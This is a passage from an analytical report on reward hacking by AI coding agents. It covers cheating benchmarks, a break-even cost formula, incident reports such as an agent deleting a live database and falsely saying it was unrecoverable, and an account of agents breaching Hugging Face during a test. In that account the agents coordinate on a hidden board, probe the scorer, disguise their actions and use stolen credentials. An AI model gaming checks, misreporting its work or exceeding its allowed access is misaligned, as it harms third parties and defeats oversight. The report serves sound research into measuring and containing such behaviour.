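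Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios are spread over 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent has to free space in a build cache, a store of compiled code that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. In a real case, the deletion would have given the user space but harmed the other team.

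| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cheated at rates of 16.6% to 44.1%. The order of neighbouring models means little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but an error of that size could not explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

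Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. The more important limitation here is that the score counts every cheat equally, whether it wastes a minute or destroys a database. The tracker provides an estimate of h in the break-even formula for an unusual set of tasks, but not of c, s or L.

### Why the rates do not compare

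Other tests from 2026 give very different figures from Gray Swan's. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of a METR test called MirrorCode. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Comparing these figures with the 4.1% for Opus 5.5 does not show that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

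One reason is that the percentages are shares of different things. Researchers have several times audited Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that one audit found cheating in 0.3% of all records and another in 3.4% of successful ones. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, then ran 22 models on 23 exercises and found that 37.1% of successes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time but did so honestly only 26.1% of the time, so they passed by cheating in about 15% of all runs. Kouremetis also gives 33.0% as the models' overall propensity to cheat, which is presumably higher than 15% because it includes failed attempts. One could therefore quote 15%, 33% or 37% as the "hack rate" from a single experiment.

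Studies also define cheating differently. The 0.3% comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute, which looked for agents that had solved an exercise by finding its answer online. It found three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. Kouremetis also counted models that read the answer from files used to run the test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts any action outside the scope of the task or against its explicit rules. METR counted as hacks some runs in which o3 wrote code to read the answers to programming puzzles, having wrongly assumed they were stored nearby, but conceded that it was unclear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

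Changing the wording of a task can move the cheating rate from one extreme to the other. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a game of chess as a test of its "ability". Astra used a chess engine (a program that plays far better than any person) in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a short definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five further games. Five games are few, but a fall from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is unlikely to be chance. Some of what testers record as cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, though that doesn't excuse Astra's failure to disclose the engine.

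Explicit rules also helped in Kouremetis's experiment. The strictest instructions, which included a list of forbidden behavior and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still achieved some of their successes by cheating, and four cheated more often after a warning. The models also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system, the kind of substitution one would expect from Greenblatt's cat-and-mouse game.

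Testers also miss some hacks, and different methods miss different ones. METR searched the same set of runs by an older Claude model in two ways, inspecting suspiciously high scores and having an AI monitor read the records. Both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor alone found two more, and the score inspection alone found one. UK AISI warns that its own figures are lower bounds because its testers may also have missed hacks. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find cheating either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models in British cybersecurity tests would not admit to cheating when questioned.

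A more reliable method is to build known loopholes into coding tasks, as Efroni (2026) did in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This removes the dispute over what happened in a given run. But it measures only how often agents use the loopholes the researcher planted, and a deployer's real systems will contain others.

Task difficulty also affects how often agents cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. This fits Greenblatt's view that cheating is worst at the limit of a model's ability. A company that gives an agent routine work may see almost no cheating at first, then much more when the agent's success leads the company to assign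 it harder jobs.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A cheating rate measured on single agents could therefore be far too low for a company that runs them in groups.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites Cursor's finding that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another test, ImpossibleBench, gave a similar result, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. In a third, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. These tests don't yet show a consistent trend that could be used to forecast where the rate of cheating will settle.

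### Rates in ordinary use

Deployers need to know how often agents cheat in real work. The closest thing to such a rate comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research organisation Transluce. Its researchers looked for two kinds of behavior in 8,600 real coding sessions, which came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from their own use of agents. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe that the work is more complete or better checked than the record supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens tests or reviews without permission, for instance by merging code into the main version of a program without approval.

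An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, scored each session against a long set of written criteria, and a second model argued against every case the judge called severe. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. So between 1.9% and 3.7% of these sessions had at least one of the two, depending on how much they overlap.

A case counted as "severe" if it had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use, or if the behavior was flagrant. In one example from the judging criteria, a user had set up a planning session in which the agent would ask questions and record the answers in a file for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer for each one and saved the results as the user's decisions. The user noticed, asked where the answers had come from, and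 had the file withdrawn. Under the judge's instructions, this counts as severe because it was so blatant, though the user lost little more than some time. The 2% figures therefore don't measure how often agents cause large or irreversible harm.

The data show that misleading reports occur in ordinary work as well as in tests designed to tempt a model. Transluce warns against using the data to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that people choose for their hardest projects would look worse than one they use for small repairs, even if both behaved identically on the same job.

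### Reports of real damage

Users' complaints are one source of evidence on how severe the misbehavior is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving. The project gathered public posts from GitHub (where programmers share code and report faults), Hacker News, LessWrong and X. An AI classifier sorted them by type of misbehavior, and the published set contains only those it labelled with at least 90% confidence. The set also leaves out posts from X and entries from the AI Incident Database, for licensing reasons.

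| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant: real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

The project describes these as reports, not verified events. Only 217 of them, or 6.0%, are labeled "reward hacking". The most common label is overeagerness, at 43.4%, and another 17.2% of reports involve destructive actions. Some of these are also reward hacking, since an agent that ignores a restriction to finish a job has found a route to apparent success that its user didn't want. Deleting a folder by mistake is not reward hacking, so someone would have to read the reports one by one to separate the two.

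The 3.4% figure is an unreliable estimate of s, the share of hacks that are severe, because people post about disasters but seldom about a skipped test. A true share of one in 10,000, as in the invented example at the start of this report, would still produce 3.4% in the collection if people were about 350 times as likely to report a severe hack as an ordinary one. That seems quite possible, since so many small hacks go unnoticed. The collection also can't be used to calculate a hack rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without incident.

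Individual cases can show how a loss comes about. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the live database after Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that the records could not be restored, which was false, and Lemkin recovered them with the platform's ordinary rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, promised a refund, and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

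The deletion looks more like overeagerness or plain error than an attempt to get a high score. The false report about the backup is closer to the overselling that Transluce measured, and it could have done more harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it might have abandoned recoverable data. Neither Lemkin nor Replit gave a figure for the loss. It was probably a few days of work and some goodwill, but the same command on a system without backups could have ruined a small business. The deployer therefore has some control over L, because separating the databases greatly reduces the damage from a whole class of mistakes, even though it doesn't make an agent more honest.

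### What checking costs

Most of the harm from reward hacking is probably the time people spend checking that nothing has gone wrong, which doesn't appear in collections of disasters. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers accepted fewer than half of the AI tool's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

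Checking for reward hacks takes an unusual amount of skilled work. METR found that both of its detection methods raised many false alarms, so people had to review the suspicious runs by hand. Some hacks were easy to recognise because the model described its strategy. To recognise others, reviewers had to know the task and read the code carefully, since a very high score can come from a clever improvement or a trick. A deployer who must hire an expert to tell the two apart has lost much of the reason for using an agent. Rogero suggests that as agents outgrow the methods for verifying their work, verification may replace writing code as the bottleneck in software.

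Deployers can avoid some of this by making cheating harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the working environment lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, without reducing the number of tasks the models completed. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The result is encouraging because a company can lock down an environment once and benefit on every later task.

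Locking down the environment might not work as well in real companies. Someone has to know that a loophole exists to close it, and a business's systems contain many more loopholes than a benchmark does. Agents may also look for ways around a block. Rogero recounts that when researchers at Qwen, the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, blocked certain actions on GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Locking down the environment also would not have prevented the 16 invented answers, because the agent in that session broke no technical barrier.

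### What agents add to productivity

The evidence on gains is also surprisingly patchy. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and another large company, with nearly 5,000 programmers in all. Those with access to an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. But the assistant was an early one that suggested the next few lines of code, and a count of completed tasks doesn't measure the quality of the work.

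METR's trial of early 2025 gave the opposite result. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

This misjudgment matters for estimating how much cheating firms would tolerate, because they buy AI based on what they think it saves. If managers share the misjudgment, a market could tolerate cheating above the break-even rate for a while. The mistake is hardest to sustain when firms measure results against a comparison group, which few do.

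The tools have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026 METR published early results from a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the results probably understated the benefit, because many programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so the gain is likely larger now, but no trial of comparable quality has measured it.

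Company surveys are less informative than trials, though they cover much more of the economy. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on its operating profit. Adoption figures therefore cannot be used to measure G, the gain per task. The gap doesn't prove that AI is unprofitable, because many of those firms were still experimenting, and a programmer who saves two hours a week may spend them on work that doesn't affect that year's profit.

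### Putting the numbers together

These figures allow a rough break-even calculation for a coding agent, measured in programmer time. Tasks in METR's first trial would have taken about two hours on average without AI. For a task of that length, the 18% saving from the follow-up makes the gain G about 22 minutes, ignoring the price of the tool. Programmers in the trial worked until they considered the task finished, so this saving already accounts for the hacks they caught and corrected. The calculation still needs an estimate of how many hacks they could miss before the losses cancel the gain.

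Nobody has measured c, but suppose that every hack that slips through eventually forces someone to redo the whole task by hand, so that c is two hours. With no severe losses, the break-even rate would then be 22/120, or 18%, the same as the share of time saved. For the newly recruited programmers, who saved 4%, it would be 4%. The programmers of early 2025 lost time, so they would not have broken even at any hack rate.

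Severe losses lower the limit, but there isn't enough data to estimate them. We can still calculate the break-even point. The expected severe loss per hack, sL, would cancel the gain if it reached G/h − c.

| Rate of undetected hacks | Where a similar figure comes from | Severe loss per hack that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's test | 43 hours |
| 2% | Roughly the rate of each severe behavior in Transluce's sessions | 16 hours |
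| 8% | Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's test | 2.5 hours |
| 18% | Break-even with no severe losses | None |
| 62.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's test | Already a loss of 54 minutes per task |

The rates in the table are only illustrations. Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which many real tasks don't, and a programmer would catch some of the hacks. Both suggest that the rate of undetected hacks in routine work is lower than the test scores. On very hard work it could be higher.

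At a hack rate of 2%, and assuming a programmer's hour costs $100, the deployer could bear an expected severe loss of $1,600 per hack. If 3.4% of hacks were severe, as a careless reading of the user reports would suggest, the agent would break even at an average severe loss of about $47,000. If one hack in 10,000 were severe, the break-even loss would be $16 million. These figures differ more than three-hundredfold because nobody knows s, the share of hacks that are severe. Most of the research effort has gone into measuring h, the hack rate, but better measurements of h would do little to narrow the range.

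Even so, the calculation helps explain why deployers keep using these agents. In ordinary programming, with backups and a person reading the results, the best current models probably cheat at well below the deployer's break-even rate. The case for deployment is much weaker when an agent has access to live systems and nobody is watching. It is weaker still when outsiders bear part of the loss. This calculation leaves that part out, as does the deployer's own.

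### Whether buyers punish cheating

There are some signs that buyers are pressing developers to reduce cheating. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. A company would be unlikely to advertise this if it thought customers didn't care. In Gray Swan's test, Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Google's newest models cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

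Commercial pressure is only one possible cause of these improvements. Developers also need honest models for their own research, and public embarrassment over the summer's break-ins during tests gave them another reason to act. Nobody seems to have published clear evidence that the market punishes hacking, which would be a fall in a model's sales or price, compared with an equally capable rival, after news of its high hack rate. Buyers have hardly had time to respond to Gray Swan's figures, which are only a few days old.

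A buyer who wanted to respond would face a further difficulty, because there are several kinds of safety. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. A bank worried about attackers and a software firm worried about faked test results might sensibly choose different models.

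Cheating may even help developers sell their models, because they advertise them with scores on public tests. Kouremetis found that cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. A customer who compares these scores would then pay more for the model that cheats best, and would discover that its score was inflated only after using it, if at all. Auditing the scores before publication would remove that advantage, and would cost far less than checking all the work the models later produce.

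## The Hugging Face breach and the danger of agents failing together

Most cheating by coding agents wastes a few hours of somebody's time. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators published accounts of the breach, so the public record is unusually full. The case doesn't fit the break-even formula well, because it happened in a test, where no deployer stood to gain anything, and because the agents helped one another, while the formula adds up hacks one at a time.

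### From impossible tasks to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not lead to the flag, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

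OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended it to work alone and without the internet. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store. During training runs in May, agents that couldn't get a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in the store. In late May an OpenAI team noticed some of this, and on June 27 a security alert led staff to the notes again. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the notes, and resumed testing on July 7 with tens of thousands of agents.

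By July 8 some of the agents had found a new way to leave notes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board over the next few days, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flag.

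On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own tasks to join in. They ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, took more credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Early on July 12 many of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

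### Who found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself when its monitoring system, which uses an AI model to sort security alerts, connected several signals that pointed to a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by autonomous agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. By then it had also reported the attack to the police. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the staff used an open-weight model instead.

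OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems led its staff to the agents. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, ten days after the agents first got in.

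Hugging Face was exceptionally well equipped to notice the breach. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker monitoring, perhaps nobody would have connected the damage to an AI test. Any count of severe incidents therefore depends on the victims' ability to notice them.

### What the agents were after

The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages from the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual cybersecurity filters turned off.

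Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, since many of them already had their flags and were confident that their tasks were impossible. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show them what the scorer checked. OpenAI's technical report leans toward the explanation that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and describes agents that looked for solutions online. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping answer keys off the internet would not have prevented the attack.

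The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained at least one action that the agent had disguised as another, though every case the investigators found was a small trial. When the agents wrote about this in their reasoning, they always discussed deceiving the automated scorer, never people. This looks more like ordinary reward hacking than a plot against OpenAI, but the same method could also hide actions from an engineer.

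The cooperation is harder to reconcile with the Redwood Research essay on fitness-seeking AIs, which predicted little of it, and with Patel's doubts about a conspiracy. Some of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others to cheat. Over 90% of the 533 agents already using the board joined the attack, and many recognised in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. A few agents refused, and some tried to obstruct the others. None of this shows that the agents shared a long-term goal, since a common short-term problem was enough to make them cooperate.

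There are reasons for caution about the investigation. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically taking the agents' side. Because Greenblatt was involved, the report isn't independent support for his claim that incidents will become more severe. The main events don't rest on his judgment, since OpenAI and Hugging Face also describe them.

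### What it cost, and whom

The only cost with a public estimate is that of OpenAI's own investigation. The company said it had used three million hours of processor time to search its logs. Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, most likely about $7 million. OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget, in which case it did less research rather than spending more money. The estimates leave out staff time, delays and damage to the company's reputation shortly before a planned sale of shares to the public.

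Hugging Face has not published a figure for its losses. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens (the passwords that programs use) as a precaution. If one in a hundred of its 18 million users followed the advice and spent ten minutes on it, they lost 30,000 hours in total, worth $1.5 million at $50 an hour. The share of users and the ten minutes are invented, but an external cost of that size can go unrecorded because it falls on so many people in such small amounts.

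Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, chose not to sue OpenAI. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI*, he asked it to publish the agents' records and contribute computing power. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* valued the requested contribution at $100 million, for cyber defence across the Hugging Face community. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by the end of July. The breach doesn't seem to have deterred investors. In early September, Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) reported that Nvidia was buying the company for $13 billion, though nobody can say what the price would have been without the breach.

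Without Hugging Face's figures, nobody can calculate what share of the losses OpenAI bore. OpenAI clearly spent a lot, but mostly on its own investigation and repairs, which don't compensate anyone outside the company.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot". The company locked away the research model and moved high-risk work into more isolated sandboxes. It also began training its models to stop and report when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. AI monitors now read the reasoning and actions of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

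OpenAI has visibly increased its investment in safety. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

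The effect on releases is harder to isolate. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the breach and that OpenAI's stated reason was the model's skill at hacking. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and its successor by the time Gray Swan launched its tracker in December. As for sales, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued throughout the pause. The breach didn't affect OpenAI's customers or their data, so they had little reason of their own to leave, and nobody seems to have published evidence that they did.

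Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) doubted that OpenAI's caution would last under market pressure, and listed several senior safety staff who had recently left the company. So far, OpenAI has slowed down and spent more but carried on, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that companies make trade-offs when hacking becomes too costly.

OpenAI already had reasoning monitors before the breach, but it wasn't running them on these tests. Its products also come with standing instructions telling the model to stay within bounds. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Some safeguards were off for a good reason, since the test was meant to measure the models' full hacking ability. Still, OpenAI had protected paying customers better than it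 had protected strangers, as one would expect of a developer that bears only part of the harm to strangers.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is probably too favorable a test, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

### Break-ins that no deployer's sums include

Other developers soon found similar cases. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted the evidence that their targets were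 real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed a separate case from its own tests of a Claude model.

Some of these cases are clearer examples of reward hacking than others. Testers had asked Anthropic's models to attack something, and the models attacked the wrong target. OpenAI's agents knew that the task allowed only one route and looked for others. In all the cases, capable models being tested on their ability to break into computers could reach computers whose owners had never agreed to take part.

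A deployer's calculation leaves such losses out. The expected gain from a task, G − h(c + sL), covers only what happens when somebody puts the model to work. Testing brings the deployer no gain, and the losses occur before the model has any customers. If T stands for the expected losses from developing and testing a model that goes on to perform N tasks, society's net gain is

N(G − h(c + sL)) − T.

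Suppose T is $100 million and the model performs a billion tasks. The loss is then ten cents per task, far less than the $20 gain in the earlier example. So society as a whole could still benefit despite a large loss in testing, provided the loss stays near that size. But the deployer has no reason to count even the ten cents, and buying a different model afterwards doesn't undo the damage. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be sold, so no customer could have refused to buy it.

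Developers do have to count the part of T that falls on them and the time they give up to avoid such losses, as OpenAI did in August and Anthropic did with its training delays. Outsiders can't learn anything about the rest of T from a low hack rate in deployed products.

### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of one model, and they had read the same paper and drawn the same wrong conclusion about the scorer. They were also stuck on the same kind of problem. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Because of these similarities, many of the agents might have cheated at the same time even without the board. The board then let one agent's discoveries reach all the others.

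We can't tell from a single attack how much of the cheating came from this contact. Vaid tested the effect of contact in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions before running it. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests passed only if the code gave a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests, so an honest agent couldn't pass, but it could give up and explain why.

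When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The sentence only described how the check worked, but agents seem to have taken it as permission to cheat.

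Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

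Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. Cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. Imitation may not explain the whole gap, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. In a related experiment, agents cheated 14% of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though they had seen no cheating.

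Warnings worked better when they came early. When agents could see one cheater and its code had no label, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to two. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Despite their size, the experiments are limited evidence about ordinary work. About 80% of the agents were copies of a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so agents could not pass by doing the job properly. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't copy the cheat in any of 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time, so not every model picks up cheating from others. The habit also didn't always last. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat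 cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

Even with those limits, the results undermine the idea that a model has one hack rate. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time alone, 94% of the time after an accepted cheat and 4% of the time after honest work. In a team of four, the chance that somebody cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%, and the expected rate in the second round is about 27%. In a team of 16 agents running the same model, the chance that somebody cheats in the first round is 69%, and the expected rate in the second round is 66%. These figures would presumably be much lower on tasks that honest work can pass, but a deployer who tested one agent and then bought 16 could still be badly wrong about the team's rate.

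Running many agents also makes it more likely that one of them will take a rare first step. If only one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a secret message board, a test of a hundred agents will almost certainly miss it, but a batch of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such agent.

### What it costs when agents fail together

Correlated failure occurs when many AI agents go wrong together for a shared reason. It can make reward hacking far more harmful even if the hack rate stays the same.

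If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of hacking on a given day and they fail independently, about 100 of them hack each day, and the number rarely falls outside 80 to 120. If they instead always act alike, perhaps because they all respond to the same broken task, none of them hack on 99 days out of 100, and all 10,000 hack on the remaining day. The average is 100 hacks a day in both cases.

If damage is proportional to the number of hacks, the two cases do the same damage on average. But damage could grow with the square of the number, so that twice as many hacks do four times the damage. This could happen if hacks combine, as they did in July, when one agent's stolen credentials gave every agent access. The number of pairs of agents that can help each other grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

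If H is the number of hacks in a day, the average of H² equals the square of the average of H plus the variance, which measures how widely H varies from day to day. For independent agents, the variance is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99, so expected damage is 100² + 99 = 10,099 units. For agents that always act alike, expected damage is 0.01 × 10,000² = 1,000,000 units, about 99 times higher.

Real agents will fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents, which is zero if they fail independently and one if they always act alike. With n agents and a hack rate of h, the variance of the number that hack is nh(1 − h)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which gives the following results.

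| Correlation between agents | Expected hacks per day | Expected damage (units) | Compared with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,099 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 19,998 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 100 | 109,089 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 100 | 505,050 | 50 times |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 99 times |

A correlation of only 0.01, which would be very hard to detect by watching a few agents, is enough to double the expected damage.

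The result depends heavily on the assumption that damage grows with the square of the number of hacks, which no one has measured. If damage grew with the number of hacks to the power of 1.5, failing together would do about ten times as much damage as failing independently. Damage can also grow more slowly than the number of hacks, as when several agents delete the same database and the first deletion does nearly all the harm. If it grew with the square root, failing together would do about a tenth as much damage as failing independently. The danger is greatest where agents can build on one another's work or where many victims need help at once, and smallest where agents can only repeat the same mistake on the same target.

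Correlation also makes the hack rate harder to measure. Lijo gives a rule of thumb that 300 clean runs are enough to be 95% confident that a rate is below 1%, but this holds only if the runs are independent. When all the agents act alike on a given day, 10,000 clean runs that day count as one observation, and a deployer would need 300 clean days to be as confident. If the agents hacked on 1% of days, a firm that tried them for a month would have a 74% chance of seeing no hacks.

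Deployers can reduce the correlation between agents' failures by keeping agents from seeing one another's work, mixing models from different developers, or running hidden tests before accepting any submission, as Vaid recommends. Each measure has drawbacks. Agents work in teams because sharing results saves effort, and isolating them gives up that saving. A firm that mixes models has to give some of its work to a model it considers second best.

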